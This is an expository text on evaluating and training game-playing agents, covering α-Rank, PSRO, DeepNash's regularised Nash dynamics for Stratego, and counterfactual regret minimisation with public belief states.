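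The sizes of the payoffs can also affect the scores when a game has two sink components. Suppose two players both earn 2 if they both choose A, 1 if they both choose B and 0 otherwise. With populations of 50 and $\alpha = 0.1$, the populations leave "both A" much more rarely than "both B", because the first deviation loses more payoff. "Both A" gets a score of about 0.99. Some implementations instead set $\alpha$ to infinity and give every worsening move the same tiny probability, so the two profiles score 0.5 each. Anyone comparing α-Rank scores from different programs should therefore check which version each one uses.

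Belonging to a sink component is limited evidence of an agent's strength. *Preference graphs* (2025), a survey of this theory, notes that a sink component can contain dominated strategies, which do worse than some alternative whatever the other players choose. Even in zero-sum games, it can contain strategies that no player uses in equilibrium. α-Rank may therefore give a positive score to an agent that a rational player would never choose. The survey also reports that every end region of replicator dynamics that leads nowhere else contains a sink component, which agrees with the earlier theorem. For games with several sink components, it describes a proposal to weight each one by how likely learning is to reach it from a given distribution of starting points. The weights would then depend on the learning process instead of the probability of rare escapes.

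*Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (2025) adds payoffs back to the graph by letting each arrow carry a weight equal to the player's gain. However, changing the probabilities of improving moves does not affect which profiles keep positive probability in the long run. *What preferences can* (2026) uses a standard result about Markov chains to show that every stationary distribution of a random walk on the graph puts all its probability on the sink components.

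### Rankings of Go, chess, soccer and poker agents

Omidshafiei and colleagues tried α-Rank on payoff tables from earlier DeepMind projects. MuJoCo soccer is a simulated two-against-two game with realistic physics. In the poker rows, a profile such as (2,3,3) gives each player's policy number, and higher numbers mean later policies.

| Game | Agents in the table | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 7 versions of AlphaGo | full version 1.0, all others 0 |
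| Chess | 56 snapshots of AlphaZero, labelled by percentage of training completed | 99.4%: 0.39; 93.9%: 0.22; 98.7%: 0.19; 94.7%: 0.14; 86.4%: 0.05 |
| MuJoCo soccer | 10 agents, A to J | C: 0.42; A: 0.17; B: 0.16; G: 0.14; J: 0.07; F: 0.04 |
| Kuhn poker, 3 players | 4 policies per player from fictitious play | (2,3,3): 0.22; (3,3,3): 0.14 |
| Kuhn poker, 4 players | 4 policies per player from fictitious play | (3,3,3,2): 0.08; (2,3,3,1): 0.07 |
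| Leduc poker, 2 players | 3 policies per player from PSRO | (0,0): 1.0 |

The Go result is unsurprising, since the full version of AlphaGo has all the components and the other six have only some of them, and there are no cycles among the seven. Elo would also put it first. In chess, most of the top snapshots come from late in training, but the one taken 86.4% of the way through ranks above those from 88.8%, 90.3% and 93.3%. More training therefore did not always produce an agent that lasted longer in the model. Only recent snapshots mattered under both α-Rank and a Nash equilibrium of the same table, although the two weighted them differently.

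Soccer is the most useful test because its table contains many cycles, which an Elo ranking would have hidden. Six of the ten agents kept a positive score under α-Rank. The top three were those the original soccer study had identified as strongest, and the other three were G, J and F. The alternative before α-Rank was to plot replicator dynamics for three agents at a time, which takes 35 plots for the seven Go agents and 27,720 for the chess snapshots.

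In Leduc poker, the top profile pairs each player's first policy. This profile is a sink component by itself, so it is an equilibrium of the table, and neither player would gain by switching to either of the two later policies that PSRO trained. A better response may exist outside the table, which has only three policies per player.

None of these games has a known correct ranking, so the tests only show that the results are plausible and agree with earlier analyses where those exist. Researchers elsewhere have used the method in the same way, including Koliou and Vouros (2025) in *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics*. They trained agents with different styles of play for a cooperative graph-colouring game, simulated every combination and ranked the combinations with α-Rank. They wanted to help an agent choose a style when its partners had learned separately.

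### The cost of adding players

Omidshafiei and colleagues describe α-Rank as tractable because its running time is polynomial in the number of strategy profiles. Finding the stationary distribution takes at most cubic time, and most entries in the transition matrix are zero. With six players and four strategies each, there are 4,096 profiles, and 99.5% of the entries are zero.

But $N$ players with $k$ strategies each have $k^N$ profiles, a number that grows exponentially with the number of players. In *α^α-Rank*, Yang, Tutunov and colleagues (2020), at Huawei and University College London, objected that the natural input is the list of $N \times k$ strategies plus a game simulator. Measured against that input, α-Rank takes exponential time. They also conjectured that finding the top-ranked profile is NP-hard, reasoning that checking a proposed answer seems to require solving the whole problem.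 That is not a proof, which would require showing that known hard problems can be translated into this one.

According to Yang and colleagues, α-Rank's creators replied that the polynomial claim is correct because the input is the payoff table, which already contains $k^N$ profiles. Yang and colleagues accept this but argue that treating the table as input only moves the exponential work to an earlier step. They compare it to calling the travelling salesman problem easy because a program can quickly find the shortest route in a list of all possible routes.

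Part of the disagreement comes from the word "agents". Omidshafiei and colleagues use it for the strategies under evaluation, while Yang and colleagues use it for the players. α-Rank does handle many strategies, such as the 56 chess snapshots. For two players, the table has only $k^2$ profiles, and α-Rank has an advantage over Nash equilibrium, which is PPAD-complete to find even in two-player general-sum tables. For ten or twenty players, any method that needs the full table is impractical.

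Yang and colleagues also estimated the cost in dollars, but their numbers are less reliable than the argument. They estimate that just building the transition matrix for 20 players with 8 strategies each would cost about a trillion dollars. But their formula gives about $1.6 \times 10^{21}$ operations, which would cost roughly \$72,000 at their stated speed and price of rented hardware. Storage is the real obstacle, because the matrix would have about $1.6 \times 10^{20}$ non-zero entries, or some 650 million terabytes at four bytes each. They also estimate that the payoffs for seven AlphaZero-type Go agents would cost \$207 million to compute, but they base such estimates on the compute used for training, and trained agents need far less to play matches.

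Their alternative, α^α-Rank, looks for a vector $x$ that the transition matrix leaves almost unchanged, by minimising

$$\frac1n \big\lVert C^{\top}x - x \big\rVert^2$$

over the $n$ profiles, with $x$ non-negative and adding up to approximately 1. It adjusts $x$ using one randomly chosen profile at a time, so it never has to store the matrix. An extended version works like double oracle, except that each player's new strategy is a best response to the top-ranked profile.

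On random matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, α^α-Rank was about 1,000 times faster than OpenSpiel's α-Rank and used half as much memory. The comparison somewhat favours α^α-Rank, because it stopped at an approximate answer. In a driving simulation with five cars, each with five driving styles, it found the expected top profile, in which all five drive sensibly. The largest test had about 33 million profiles and ran on a single computer with 64 GB of memory. Yang and colleagues do not claim better worst-case performance, and the vector $x$ still has one entry for every profile unless the extended version keeps the strategy lists short.

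### Rankings from a limited number of matches

Sampling errors in an empirical game matter more for α-Rank than for a method that uses the size of payoffs, because at large $\alpha$ an error about which of two strategies wins can change the whole ranking. In the earlier game of rock, paper, scissors and a fourth strategy that narrowly beats all three, the fourth strategy is the only sink component and scores 1.0. If unlucky matches make rock appear to beat it, all four strategies fall into one cycle, and the scores become 0.4 for rock, 0.3 for the fourth strategy, 0.2 for paper and 0.1 for scissors.

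Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, calculated how many matches are enough. When $\alpha$ is infinite, α-Rank only needs the order of the payoffs. If payoffs lie between $-M$ and $M$ and any two that must be compared differ by at least $\Delta$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every comparison is correct if each of the $|S|$ profiles has more than

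$$\frac{8M^2}{\Delta^2}\,\log\frac{2|S|K}{\delta}$$

matches, where $K$ is the number of players. For two players with ten agents each, payoffs of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss and $\delta = 0.1$, this comes to about 6,600 matches per pairing if the closest win rates are five percentage points apart. If they are one point apart, it is about 166,000. For a finite $\alpha$, the corresponding bound grows exponentially with $\alpha$, so it is of little practical use.

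In practice nobody knows the smallest gap beforehand, and most comparisons are easier than the hardest one. Rowland and colleagues therefore designed ResponseGraphUCB, which lists every pair of profiles that differ in one player's strategy and keeps a confidence interval for each payoff. It plays more matches for pairs whose intervals overlap, removes a pair once its intervals separate, and stops when no pairs remain. The resulting graph is correct with probability at least $1-\delta$. If two payoffs are equal, the procedure may never stop. If the match budget runs out first, another method from the same paper turns the remaining payoff intervals into an interval for each agent's score.

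ResponseGraphUCB settles every comparison, even those that cannot affect the scores, such as comparisons among the other agents when one agent beats them all. *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain* (2021) instead keeps a probability distribution over the possible payoffs and plays the match whose result should reveal the most about the final ranking.

### α-Rank inside PSRO

Omidshafiei and colleagues also suggested using α-Rank in training. Paul Muller and others at DeepMind tried it as PSRO's meta-strategy solver in *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* and found it unreliable with ordinary best responses. Their counterexample is a symmetric zero-sum game with five strategies. The table shows the row player's payoffs, with 10 and 0.1 as example values for the paper's two adjustable constants.

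| | A | B | C | D | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −10 | 1 | 10 | −0.1 |
| B | 10 | 0 | −100 | 1 | −0.1 |
| C | −1 | 100 | 0 | −10 | −0.1 |
| D | −10 | −1 | 10 | 0 | −0.1 |
| X | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

X beats everything by a small margin, so α-Rank gives it a score of 1 in the full game. If PSRO starts with C, the best response is D. α-Rank then puts all its weight on D, and the best response to D is A. In the same way, the best response to A is B. Once the population contains A, B, C and D, their scores are 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The best response to this mixture is C, because C wins 100 against B. C is already in the population, so PSRO stops without finding X.

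The cause is a mismatch between the solver, which counts only who wins, and the oracle, which maximises average payoff. Muller and colleagues replaced the oracle with a preference-based best response, which picks the strategy that beats the largest share of the current mixture:

$$\arg\max_{\sigma} \sum_i \pi_i\,\mathbb{1}\big[M^1(\sigma,s_i) > M^2(\sigma,s_i)\big].$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the weight of strategy $s_i$, and $M^1$ and $M^2$ are the payoffs of the new strategy and its opponent. The bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. In the example, X scores 1 and the next best, B, scores 1/2, so the oracle finds X.

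With this oracle, PSRO provably reaches the sink component of any symmetric two-player game, though it may find only part of a cycle there. In other games, it can get stuck before it reaches a sink component. If the oracle may return only strategies not yet in the population, PSRO finds at least one complete sink component. This can take a lot of computation, since a component may contain a large part of the game. Standard reinforcement learning maximises average payoff, so it can serve as the preference-based oracle only in some games, such as symmetric two-player games where every match is simply won or lost.

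The experiments tested the solver and the oracle separately. In randomly generated general-sum games with up to five players and 30 strategies each, the new oracle found more of the sink components than ordinary best responses did. The poker experiments used ordinary best responses and compared solvers by NashConv, although α-Rank does not aim for a Nash equilibrium. In two-player Kuhn poker, α-Rank, an exact Nash solver and projected replicator dynamics lowered NashConv at about the same rate. In two-player Leduc poker, α-Rank was competitive with the Nash solver. In three-player Leduc poker, where an exact Nash solver is impractical, α-Rank lowered NashConv fastest. Projected replicator dynamics eventually reached a similar level, but for much of training it did worse than weighting all policies equally.

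## DeepNash: learning Stratego without search

DeepNash, DeepMind's agent for Stratego, trains one neural network by self-play. A single learner tends to cycle through strategies, which is why PSRO keeps a population of past policies. DeepNash instead uses a learning rule that stops the cycling, so the latest version of the network is the one that plays. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* introduced the agent as a preprint in June 2022, and *Science* published it that December.

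### Why Stratego is hard

Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10 by 10 board before the first move. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, it attacks, the players reveal both ranks, and the lower-ranked piece leaves the board. Ranks run from the Marshal (10) down to the Scout (2) and the Spy, but a Spy that attacks the Marshal captures it, and a Bomb destroys any attacker except a Miner. The player who captures the enemy Flag wins.

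Stratego combines a huge game tree with a huge amount of hidden information.

| Game | Nodes in the game tree | Possible private setups per player |
|---|---|---|
| No-limit Texas hold'em | about $10^{164}$ | 1,326 |
| Go | about $10^{360}$ | none |
| Stratego | about $10^{535}$ | about $1.4 \times 10^{33}$ |

The last figure is the number of ways to arrange 40 pieces when some are identical, such as the eight Scouts and six Bombs. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) also gives a count of over $10^{33}$. The DeepNash paper gives $10^{66}$ for each player, but that is the number of possible setups for both players combined.

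The strongest poker programs search ahead during play, which requires tracking every hand each player could be holding. The computation grows with the number of possibilities, so it is manageable for 1,326 poker hands but infeasible for $10^{33}$ Stratego setups. A Stratego game can also last hundreds of moves, while a hand of poker ends after a few decisions, so a Stratego player may not know for a long time whether a move was good.

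Chess-style search has a further problem in Stratego because a position has no value independent of the players' policies. Suppose a player is considering attacking an unknown piece that has never moved. The attack's value depends on how often the opponent places a Bomb on that square, which is part of the opponent's policy for setting up the pieces before the game. Search therefore requires the opponent's policy, which is also part of what it is meant to compute.

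Earlier programs had not got past amateur level at full Stratego. Pipeline PSRO had beaten the existing programs at Barrage Stratego, but that version uses only eight pieces a side.

### Changing the reward so that learning settles

The learning rule behind DeepNash is regularised Nash dynamics, or R-NaD. It repeats three steps:

1. Take a reference policy for each player, and change the rewards so that players pay for departing from it.
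2. Let both players learn by replicator dynamics in the changed game until their policies stop moving.
3. Make the policies they have reached the new references, and return to step 1.

In a one-shot game, let $\pi_i$ be player $i$'s policy, $\mu_i$ the reference and $a_i$ the action that the player chooses. The payment for that action is

$$c_i(a_i) = \eta\,\big[\log \pi_i(a_i) - \log \mu_i(a_i)\big],$$

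where the number $\eta$ sets the size of the payments. If $r_i$ is the player's original reward and $c_{-i}$ the opponent's payment, the changed reward is $r_i - c_i + c_{-i}$.

A player loses reward when it chooses an action more often than the reference policy does, and gains reward when it chooses the action less often. The opponent's reward changes by the opposite amount, so the game stays zero-sum.

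For example, suppose the reference shows heads half the time, the player shows heads 90% of the time, and $\eta = 0.2$. Each time the player shows heads, the payment is $0.2\log 1.8 \approx 0.12$. Each time the player shows tails, the bonus is about 0.32. On average the player pays about 0.07 per round. This average is $\eta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i,\mu_i) = \sum_a \pi_i(a)\log\frac{\pi_i(a)}{\mu_i(a)},$$

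a measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is zero only if they are the same.

The payments move the equilibrium, so the policies reached in step 2 are usually not an equilibrium of the original game. Step 3 corrects this. If learning ends exactly at the reference policies, every payment is zero, so the players are also in equilibrium under the original rewards.

The idea comes from Perolat and colleagues, whose 2020 paper on Poincaré recurrence proposed the changed reward as a cure for it. They prove that each new reference is closer to the equilibrium $\pi^*$ than the last one:

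$$\sum_i \mathrm{KL}(\pi_i^*,\pi_i^{k}) \le \sum_i \mathrm{KL}(\pi_i^*,\pi_i^{k-1}) - \sum_i \mathrm{KL}(\pi_i^{k},\pi_i^{k-1}).$$

Here $\pi^k$ is the result of the $k$th round. The right-hand side subtracts the distance the reference has just moved, so progress stops only when the reference stops moving. Researchers have since used the scheme to train language models on human preferences.

### The Lyapunov function

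The method works only if learning in step 2 converges to a fixed point. Perolat and colleagues prove that it does using a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the fixed point and decreases as learning proceeds from any other point.

For a one-shot zero-sum game the argument is short. Let $u$ be player 1's average payoff in the original game, and let

$$U(\pi_1,\pi_2) = u(\pi_1,\pi_2) - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1,\mu_1) + \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2,\mu_2)$$

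be the average payoff in the changed game. Write $\hat\pi$ for the equilibrium of the changed game, and measure the learners' distance from it by

$$\Xi = \mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi_1,\pi_1) + \mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi_2,\pi_2).$$

Under replicator dynamics, the logarithm of an action's probability grows at a rate equal to the action's payoff minus the player's average payoff. Putting that into the derivative of $\Xi$ and collecting terms gives

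$$\frac{d\Xi}{dt} = -\big[U(\hat\pi_1,\pi_2) - U(\pi_1,\hat\pi_2)\big] - \eta\,\Xi.$$

The bracket can't be negative. Since $\hat\pi$ is an equilibrium, player 1 gets at least the value of the changed game by playing $\hat\pi_1$, and at most that value when playing against $\hat\pi_2$. So $\Xi$ falls at a rate of at least $\eta\,\Xi$, and after time $t$ it is at most $e^{-\eta t}$ times its starting value. This also shows that the changed game has only one equilibrium, because learners converge to the same policies from any starting point that gives every action some probability.

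When $\eta = 0$, the learners cycle again. In matching pennies the bracket is then zero at every point, so $\Xi$ stays constant during learning. It equals $-\tfrac12\log(16H)$, where $H = x(1-x)\,y(1-y)$ is the quantity conserved as the learners cycle.

### Matching pennies with a moving reference

The DeepNash paper illustrates the method with matching pennies, in which player 1 wins if the coins match. The regularization parameter $\eta$ is 0.2, and both players' reference policies start by playing heads with probability 0.999, about as far from equilibrium as possible.

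Learning stops when neither player gains by shifting probability between heads and tails. If $x$ and $y$ are the two probabilities of heads, and $x_0$ and $y_0$ those of the references, this happens when

$$\log\frac{x}{1-x} = \log\frac{x_0}{1-x_0} + \frac{2(2y-1)}{\eta}, \qquad \log\frac{y}{1-y} = \log\frac{y_0}{1-y_0} - \frac{2(2x-1)}{\eta}.$$

Solving these equations repeatedly, with each solution as the next reference, gives the following sequence.

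| Round | Player 1 shows heads | Player 2 shows heads | NashConv in the original game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.999 | 0.999 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

In the first round, player 2 has a strong incentive to switch away from heads because player 1 plays it nearly all the time. Player 1 has less incentive to change and stays close to the reference. By the second round the references are no longer extreme, and from then on each round cuts the distance to equilibrium by a factor of about five.

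A smaller $\eta$ lets the first round end closer to the true equilibrium but lowers the guaranteed rate of convergence within a round, which is proportional to $\eta$. With $\eta = 1$, the reward adjustments are so large that the first round barely leaves the reference policy and ends at about 0.9999 and 0.993. With $\eta = 0.02$, it ends at 0.54 and 0.47, close to the true equilibrium. Cutting $\Xi$ to a hundredth takes at most 4.6 units of time with $\eta = 1$, 23 with $\eta = 0.2$ and 230 with $\eta = 0.02$.

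A small $\eta$ causes a second problem, because the reward transformation has to outweigh the outward drift that finite steps produce. In matching pennies, updates with step size $\delta$ in the log-odds spiral inwards near the equilibrium only if $\delta < 2\eta/(1+\eta^2)$. This limit is 0.38 for $\eta = 0.2$ and 0.04 for $\eta = 0.02$.

### From one move to many

In a game with many moves, each move subtracts $\eta\log(\pi/\mu)$ from the acting player's reward and adds it to the opponent's. The game stays zero-sum and $\Xi$ still falls exponentially, but at rate $\eta\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is roughly the smallest probability with which the opponent and chance allow any information state to come up. Dividing each adjustment by the probability for its own information state removes $\zeta$ from the rate, but it makes the adjustments in rare positions enormous and learning from sampled games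 harder, so Perolat and colleagues recommend not dividing.

In Stratego $\zeta$ would be tiny, so the theorem guarantees convergence, but not in a useful amount of time. Step 3 also has a gap, because the proof that the references converge assumes that every equilibrium of the game gives every action a positive probability in every information state. That fails in Stratego, where no sensible policy moves the Marshal into a known Bomb. Perolat and colleagues conjecture that the result holds without this assumption.

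They also tested the method with neural networks on small games. In Leduc poker, gradually lowering $\eta$ from 1 to 0.05 brought NashConv to 0.10, slightly below the best published result for neural fictitious self-play, 0.12. With lower final values of $\eta$, the algorithm sometimes diverged, as the limit on step size would suggest. Keeping $\eta$ fixed and moving the reference every 75,000 steps worked even when $\eta$ was very high. This robustness matters more for a game like Stratego, where a single training run takes too much computation to allow a long search over settings.

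### Neural replicator dynamics

Replicator dynamics is an equation for updating a table of probabilities. To run it with a neural network, DeepNash uses neural replicator dynamics (NeuRD), which Hennes, Morrill and colleagues developed at DeepMind and described in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019).

A policy network usually produces one number per action, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The standard training method, policy gradient, adjusts the network in the direction that increases average reward. Let $q(a)$ be the estimated value of action $a$, and $v$ the average value under the current policy. With a separate logit for each action, the two methods change that logit in proportion to

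$$\text{policy gradient: } \pi(a)\,\big[q(a)-v\big], \qquad \text{NeuRD: } q(a)-v.$$

The extra factor $\pi(a)$ comes from differentiating through the softmax, and NeuRD leaves that step out. The change takes one line of code. It matters when an action the policy rarely plays becomes good again, which happens often against a learning opponent. If the action's probability is 0.001, policy gradient raises its logit a thousand times more slowly than NeuRD does.

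Hennes and colleagues show the effect in repeated matching pennies, against an opponent who shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. The regret of Hedge, to which NeuRD reduces when there is only one decision to make, stays nearly constant however long the match is, while the regret of policy gradient grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. When the learner also has a third action that forfeits the round, policy gradient's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so it doesn't learn to adapt over longer matches. They tuned policy gradient's step size separately for each match length, so poor tuning doesn't explain the result.

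On its own, NeuRD guarantees only that the average policy approaches equilibrium. DeepNash applies it to the changed rewards, so that the current policy can converge as well.

### Scaling up to Stratego

DeepNash's network takes in a stack of 10 by 10 grids showing the player's own pieces, the public information about every piece, and the last 40 moves. The network's body is a U-Net, a design from image processing that compresses a grid into a coarse summary and expands it again, with shortcuts that preserve fine detail. The network outputs an estimate of who will win and separate probability distributions for the setup, the piece to move, and where to move it.

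DeepNash's network does not explicitly list the opponent's possible pieces with their probabilities, so any inference about hidden pieces has to happen inside the network. Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information*, argue that explicit modelling would be ineffective early in the game, when a player knows almost nothing about the other side. Two games that differ only in older moves can give the network the same input, so its policy is not quite the policy over information states that the theory assumes.

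The three steps of R-NaD carry over with approximations:

- The reward change uses a saved copy of the network as the reference policy.
- For the dynamics, NeuRD needs to know how good each move was, although the game's only real reward comes at the end. The network's own estimate of who is winning fills in for the missing rewards. A correction called v-trace, adapted to games in which two players take turns, reweights the data when a slightly older version of the network played the games.
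- The update happens on a schedule, whether or not learning has come to rest. To avoid a jolt, the reward shifts gradually from the old reference to the new one.

Training took 7.21 million steps of 768 self-play games each, or about 5.5 billion games in total. Sokota and colleagues estimate that the computation cost millions of dollars.

A trained softmax policy gives every legal move some probability, including terrible ones, so the risk of a blunder adds up over a long game. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious blunder on each of 300 moves, the chance of at least one is 26%. DeepNash's last stage of training, fine-tuning, removes the least likely moves from the policy and rounds the probabilities of the others. In the version of R-NaD that DeepMind shared through OpenSpiel, the cut-off is 3% and probabilities are rounded to multiples of 1/32. However, equilibrium sometimes calls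 for an unusual move a small fraction of the time, and a policy without such moves is easier for an opponent to predict.

During play, a few hand-written rules also filter out mistakes that remain after training. One of these rules looks two steps ahead, so the agent does use a little search.

### Results against programs and people

DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against each of eight Stratego programs, none of which it had played during training. Several of the programs had won the Computer Stratego World Championship, but none played much better than an amateur, so a policy could beat them all and still have serious weaknesses.

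In April 2022, DeepNash played 50 ranked games against expert humans on Gravon, the largest online Stratego platform, and won 42 of them (84%). This placed it third in the platform's rankings for both the year and all time. Fifty games is a small sample, but if the games were independent, the result would be consistent with a true win rate of about 71% to 92%, well above half.

Vincent de Boer, a former world champion and a co-author of the paper, played against DeepNash and said its ranking did not surprise him. He expected it would do very well at the human World Championships, which it never entered. Sokota and colleagues, who built a stronger Stratego agent in 2025, write that the best human players were still better than DeepNash.

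The results are weaker evidence of how close DeepNash is to equilibrium. The usual check in a game this large is to train an opponent specifically to beat the agent, and the DeepNash paper doesn't report this test for the full game. Opponents on Gravon also played too few games against DeepNash to learn much about its habits. A player who noticed a recurring weakness after a hundred games might do much better than 16%.

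The win rates are for the network, the fine-tuning and the hand-made filters together, so they don't show how strong a policy R-NaD produces by itself. The filters also make it harder to claim that the agent learned Stratego entirely from scratch, although they seem to remove errors more than supply strategy.

### Learned bluffs

DeepNash varies its opening setups, so an opponent who plays it repeatedly can't memorise where its pieces are. It usually puts the Flag on the back row behind Bombs, as people do, but occasionally leaves it without that protection. During the game it also randomises between moves that look about equally good.

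DeepNash gives up material for information. In one game against a human, it lost a Major (7) and a Colonel (8) early on, while the opponent kept every piece ranked 7 or higher. In return, it had identified the opponent's Marshal, General, one Colonel and two Majors, and most of its own strong pieces were still hidden. The network's estimate of its chance of winning was 70%, and it won. DeepNash also hides information about its own pieces. Moving a piece reveals that it isn't a Bomb or the Flag, and Lopatka, in *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego*, notes that DeepNash kept some pieces still, which left the opponent unsure of their rank.

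In another game, DeepNash used a Scout, one of the weakest pieces, to chase a Colonel that it had already identified. The opponent couldn't see the Scout's rank and concluded that it was probably the Marshal. He tried to lure it into an ambush by his Spy, the only piece that can capture a Marshal by attacking it. DeepNash risked a Scout and eliminated the Spy, which left its Marshal much safer.

Nobody programmed this behaviour or rewarded it. It follows from maximising payoff against an opponent who is doing the same, and Kuhn poker is small enough to show how. Suppose the first player has a queen and passes. The second player has a jack or a king with equal probability, always bets with the king, and bets with the jack with probability $b$. The first player loses 1 by folding. Calling wins 2 against the jack and loses 2 against the king, for an average of

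$$\frac{2b - 2}{1+b}.$$

If the second player never bluffs, $b$ is 0 and calling loses 2, so the first player should always fold a queen. But then the second player could bet the jack and win 1 against every queen, instead of passing and losing 1. If the second player always bluffs, $b$ is 1 and calling breaks even, so the first player should always call with a queen, and each bluff against it then loses 2. At $b = 1/3$, folding and calling both lose 1, so a first player holding a queen cannot exploit an opponent who bets the jack a third of the time.

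Chasing in Stratego has the same structure as matching pennies. If only strong pieces ever chased a Colonel, the opponent would know to run from any pursuer, and chasing with a Scout would carry no risk. If Scouts chased too often, the opponent would turn and capture them. Self-play finds the balance through the same feedback, because chasing with a weak piece works better when opponents retreat too readily. But ordinary learners, as in matching pennies, would cycle indefinitely between bluffing too often and too rarely. R-NaD adjusts the rewards to make play converge to a stable mixture.

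Guinness reports in *Here's how a new AI mastered the tricky game of Stratego* that the researchers were wary of words such as "bluff" and "deception", which may refer to mental states that DeepNash cannot have. The calculation for Kuhn poker involves no such states, only the payoffs and the fact that one player cannot see the other's card.

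## Student of Games: one search method for chess, Go, poker and Scotland Yard

DeepNash chooses nearly every move by running its network once. The strongest chess, Go and poker programs also search ahead before each move, but the search algorithms for poker had little in common with those for chess and Go. Student of Games plays both kinds of game with a single algorithm. Like AlphaZero, it combines self-play learning with search, but it bases the search on counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which can handle hidden information.

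### Counterfactual regret minimisation

CFR runs regret matching separately at every information state. To do that it needs a payoff for each action at that state, although the result of the hand also depends on everything before and after it. CFR uses the counterfactual value. For action $a$ at player $i$'s information state $s$, it is

$$v_i(s,a) = \sum_{h \in s} P_{-i}(h)\,u_i(h,a).$$

Here $P_{-i}(h)$ is the probability that chance and the opponent's choices would produce history $h$ if player $i$ did everything possible to get there. The term $u_i(h,a)$ is player $i$'s average payoff from playing $a$ at $h$ when both players follow their current policies afterwards. In round $t$, CFR computes the regret for each action and adds it to a running total:

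$$r^t(s,a) = v_i^t(s,a) - \sum_b \pi^t(s,b)\,v_i^t(s,b), \qquad R^t(s,a) = R^{t-1}(s,a) + r^t(s,a).$$

Regret matching then turns the totals into the next policy, which plays each action in proportion to its positive total.

In an example from Kuhn poker, both players start with uniform policies, and the first player holds the queen, passes and then faces a bet. The opponent has the jack or the king. Each deal has probability 1/6 and the opponent bets half the time, so each history has a weight of 1/12. Folding loses 1 in both histories, so its counterfactual value is −1/6. Calling wins 2 against the jack and loses 2 against the king, so its value is 0. The uniform policy's value is −1/12. The regrets are therefore −1/12 for folding and 1/12 for calling, and the next policy always calls.

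After the first round, the opponent also has positive regret for betting with the jack and with the king, so in the second round they always bet. Each history now has a weight of 1/6. Folding is worth −1/3 and calling is still worth 0. Since the current policy already calls, the new regrets are −1/3 and 0, and the totals become −5/12 for folding and 1/12 for calling. The first player now always opens with a bet when holding the queen, so they never reach this information state. CFR updates it anyway, because the weights leave out the player's own choices.

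A variant called CFR+ resets negative regret totals to zero after every round. Suppose the opponent stops bluffing with the jack in the third round. The opponent then bets only with the king, so folding is worth −1/6 and calling −1/3, and folding gains a regret of 1/6. In plain CFR this raises the total for folding to −1/4, and the player keeps calling. In CFR+ the total for folding rises from 0 to 1/6, while the total for calling is 1/12, so the player folds two thirds of the time. CFR+ was central to solving two-player limit hold'em in 2015, and Student of Games uses it too.

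Both versions go through the whole game tree on every iteration, which is impossible in no-limit hold'em. A program that uses CFR there has to stop at some depth and estimate the values of the positions below it.

### Why ordinary search fails

Chess programs look a few moves ahead, value each position they reach, and choose the move that leads to the best one. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, use a version of rock-paper-scissors to show what goes wrong with this method when some information is hidden. A win is worth 2 points if either player chose scissors and 1 point otherwise. In equilibrium, each player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%.

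Suppose player 1 searches one move ahead and knows the exact equilibrium value of each position. Against an opponent who plays the equilibrium policy, rock, paper and scissors all average 0. The search therefore returns three equal values, which are not enough to work out the equilibrium proportions of 40%, 40% and 20%. A player who broke the tie by always choosing rock would lose to paper every time. Rock is worth less the more often player 1 plays it, whereas the value of a chess move does not depend on how often a player would choose it.

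A common way to handle hidden information is to guess it many times and search each guess. Schmid and colleagues tested one such method, information set Monte Carlo tree search, in Leduc poker. They tried many settings and up to 10,000 simulations per decision, and the lowest exploitability the method reached was 465 thousandths of a chip per hand. An ordinary policy-gradient learner that did not search reached 78 thousandths.

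### Public belief states

The solution is to treat a public belief state as the position. A public state is everything that both players have seen, such as the betting and the shared cards in poker. A public belief state adds two probability distributions, one for each player, over the information states that player could be in. Schmid and colleagues write it as $\beta = (s_{\text{pub}}, r)$ and call $r$ the players' ranges.

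Brown and colleagues explain why this works with an imaginary referee. Two players each receive one of 52 cards, but only the referee sees them. On each turn, a player announces the probability of folding, calling and raising for every card they might hold, and the referee looks at the real card and draws an action from those probabilities. Everyone can then use Bayes' rule to update the probability that the player holds each card. This game has no private information, yet it is strategically the same as the original. A position consists of the public actions and 104 probabilities, and a move consists of 156 probabilities.

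In the modified rock-paper-scissors, the public belief state after player 1's move is the list of probabilities with which player 1 chose each action. Each list has a definite value. Always playing rock is worth −1 to player 1, since player 2 can answer with paper. The uniform policy is worth −1/3, because player 2 can earn 1/3 by always playing rock, and the 40–40–20 policy is worth 0. A search over these lists finds the equilibrium.

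The value network in such a search has to take the beliefs as input. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that a position has no well-defined value given only the public history, and that the opponent cannot condition on a position that includes a player's private card. The network also has to return more than one number, because CFR needs a counterfactual value for every information state of both players. In two-player hold'em, where each player has 1,326 possible hands, that makes 2,652 values.

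With such a network, a program can run CFR on just the next few moves. The beliefs at the edge of this small tree depend on the current policies, so in every round the program recomputes them, gets new values from the network, and passes those values back up the tree. The part of a game that starts from a public belief state is called a subgame.

### Safe re-solving, DeepStack and ReBeL

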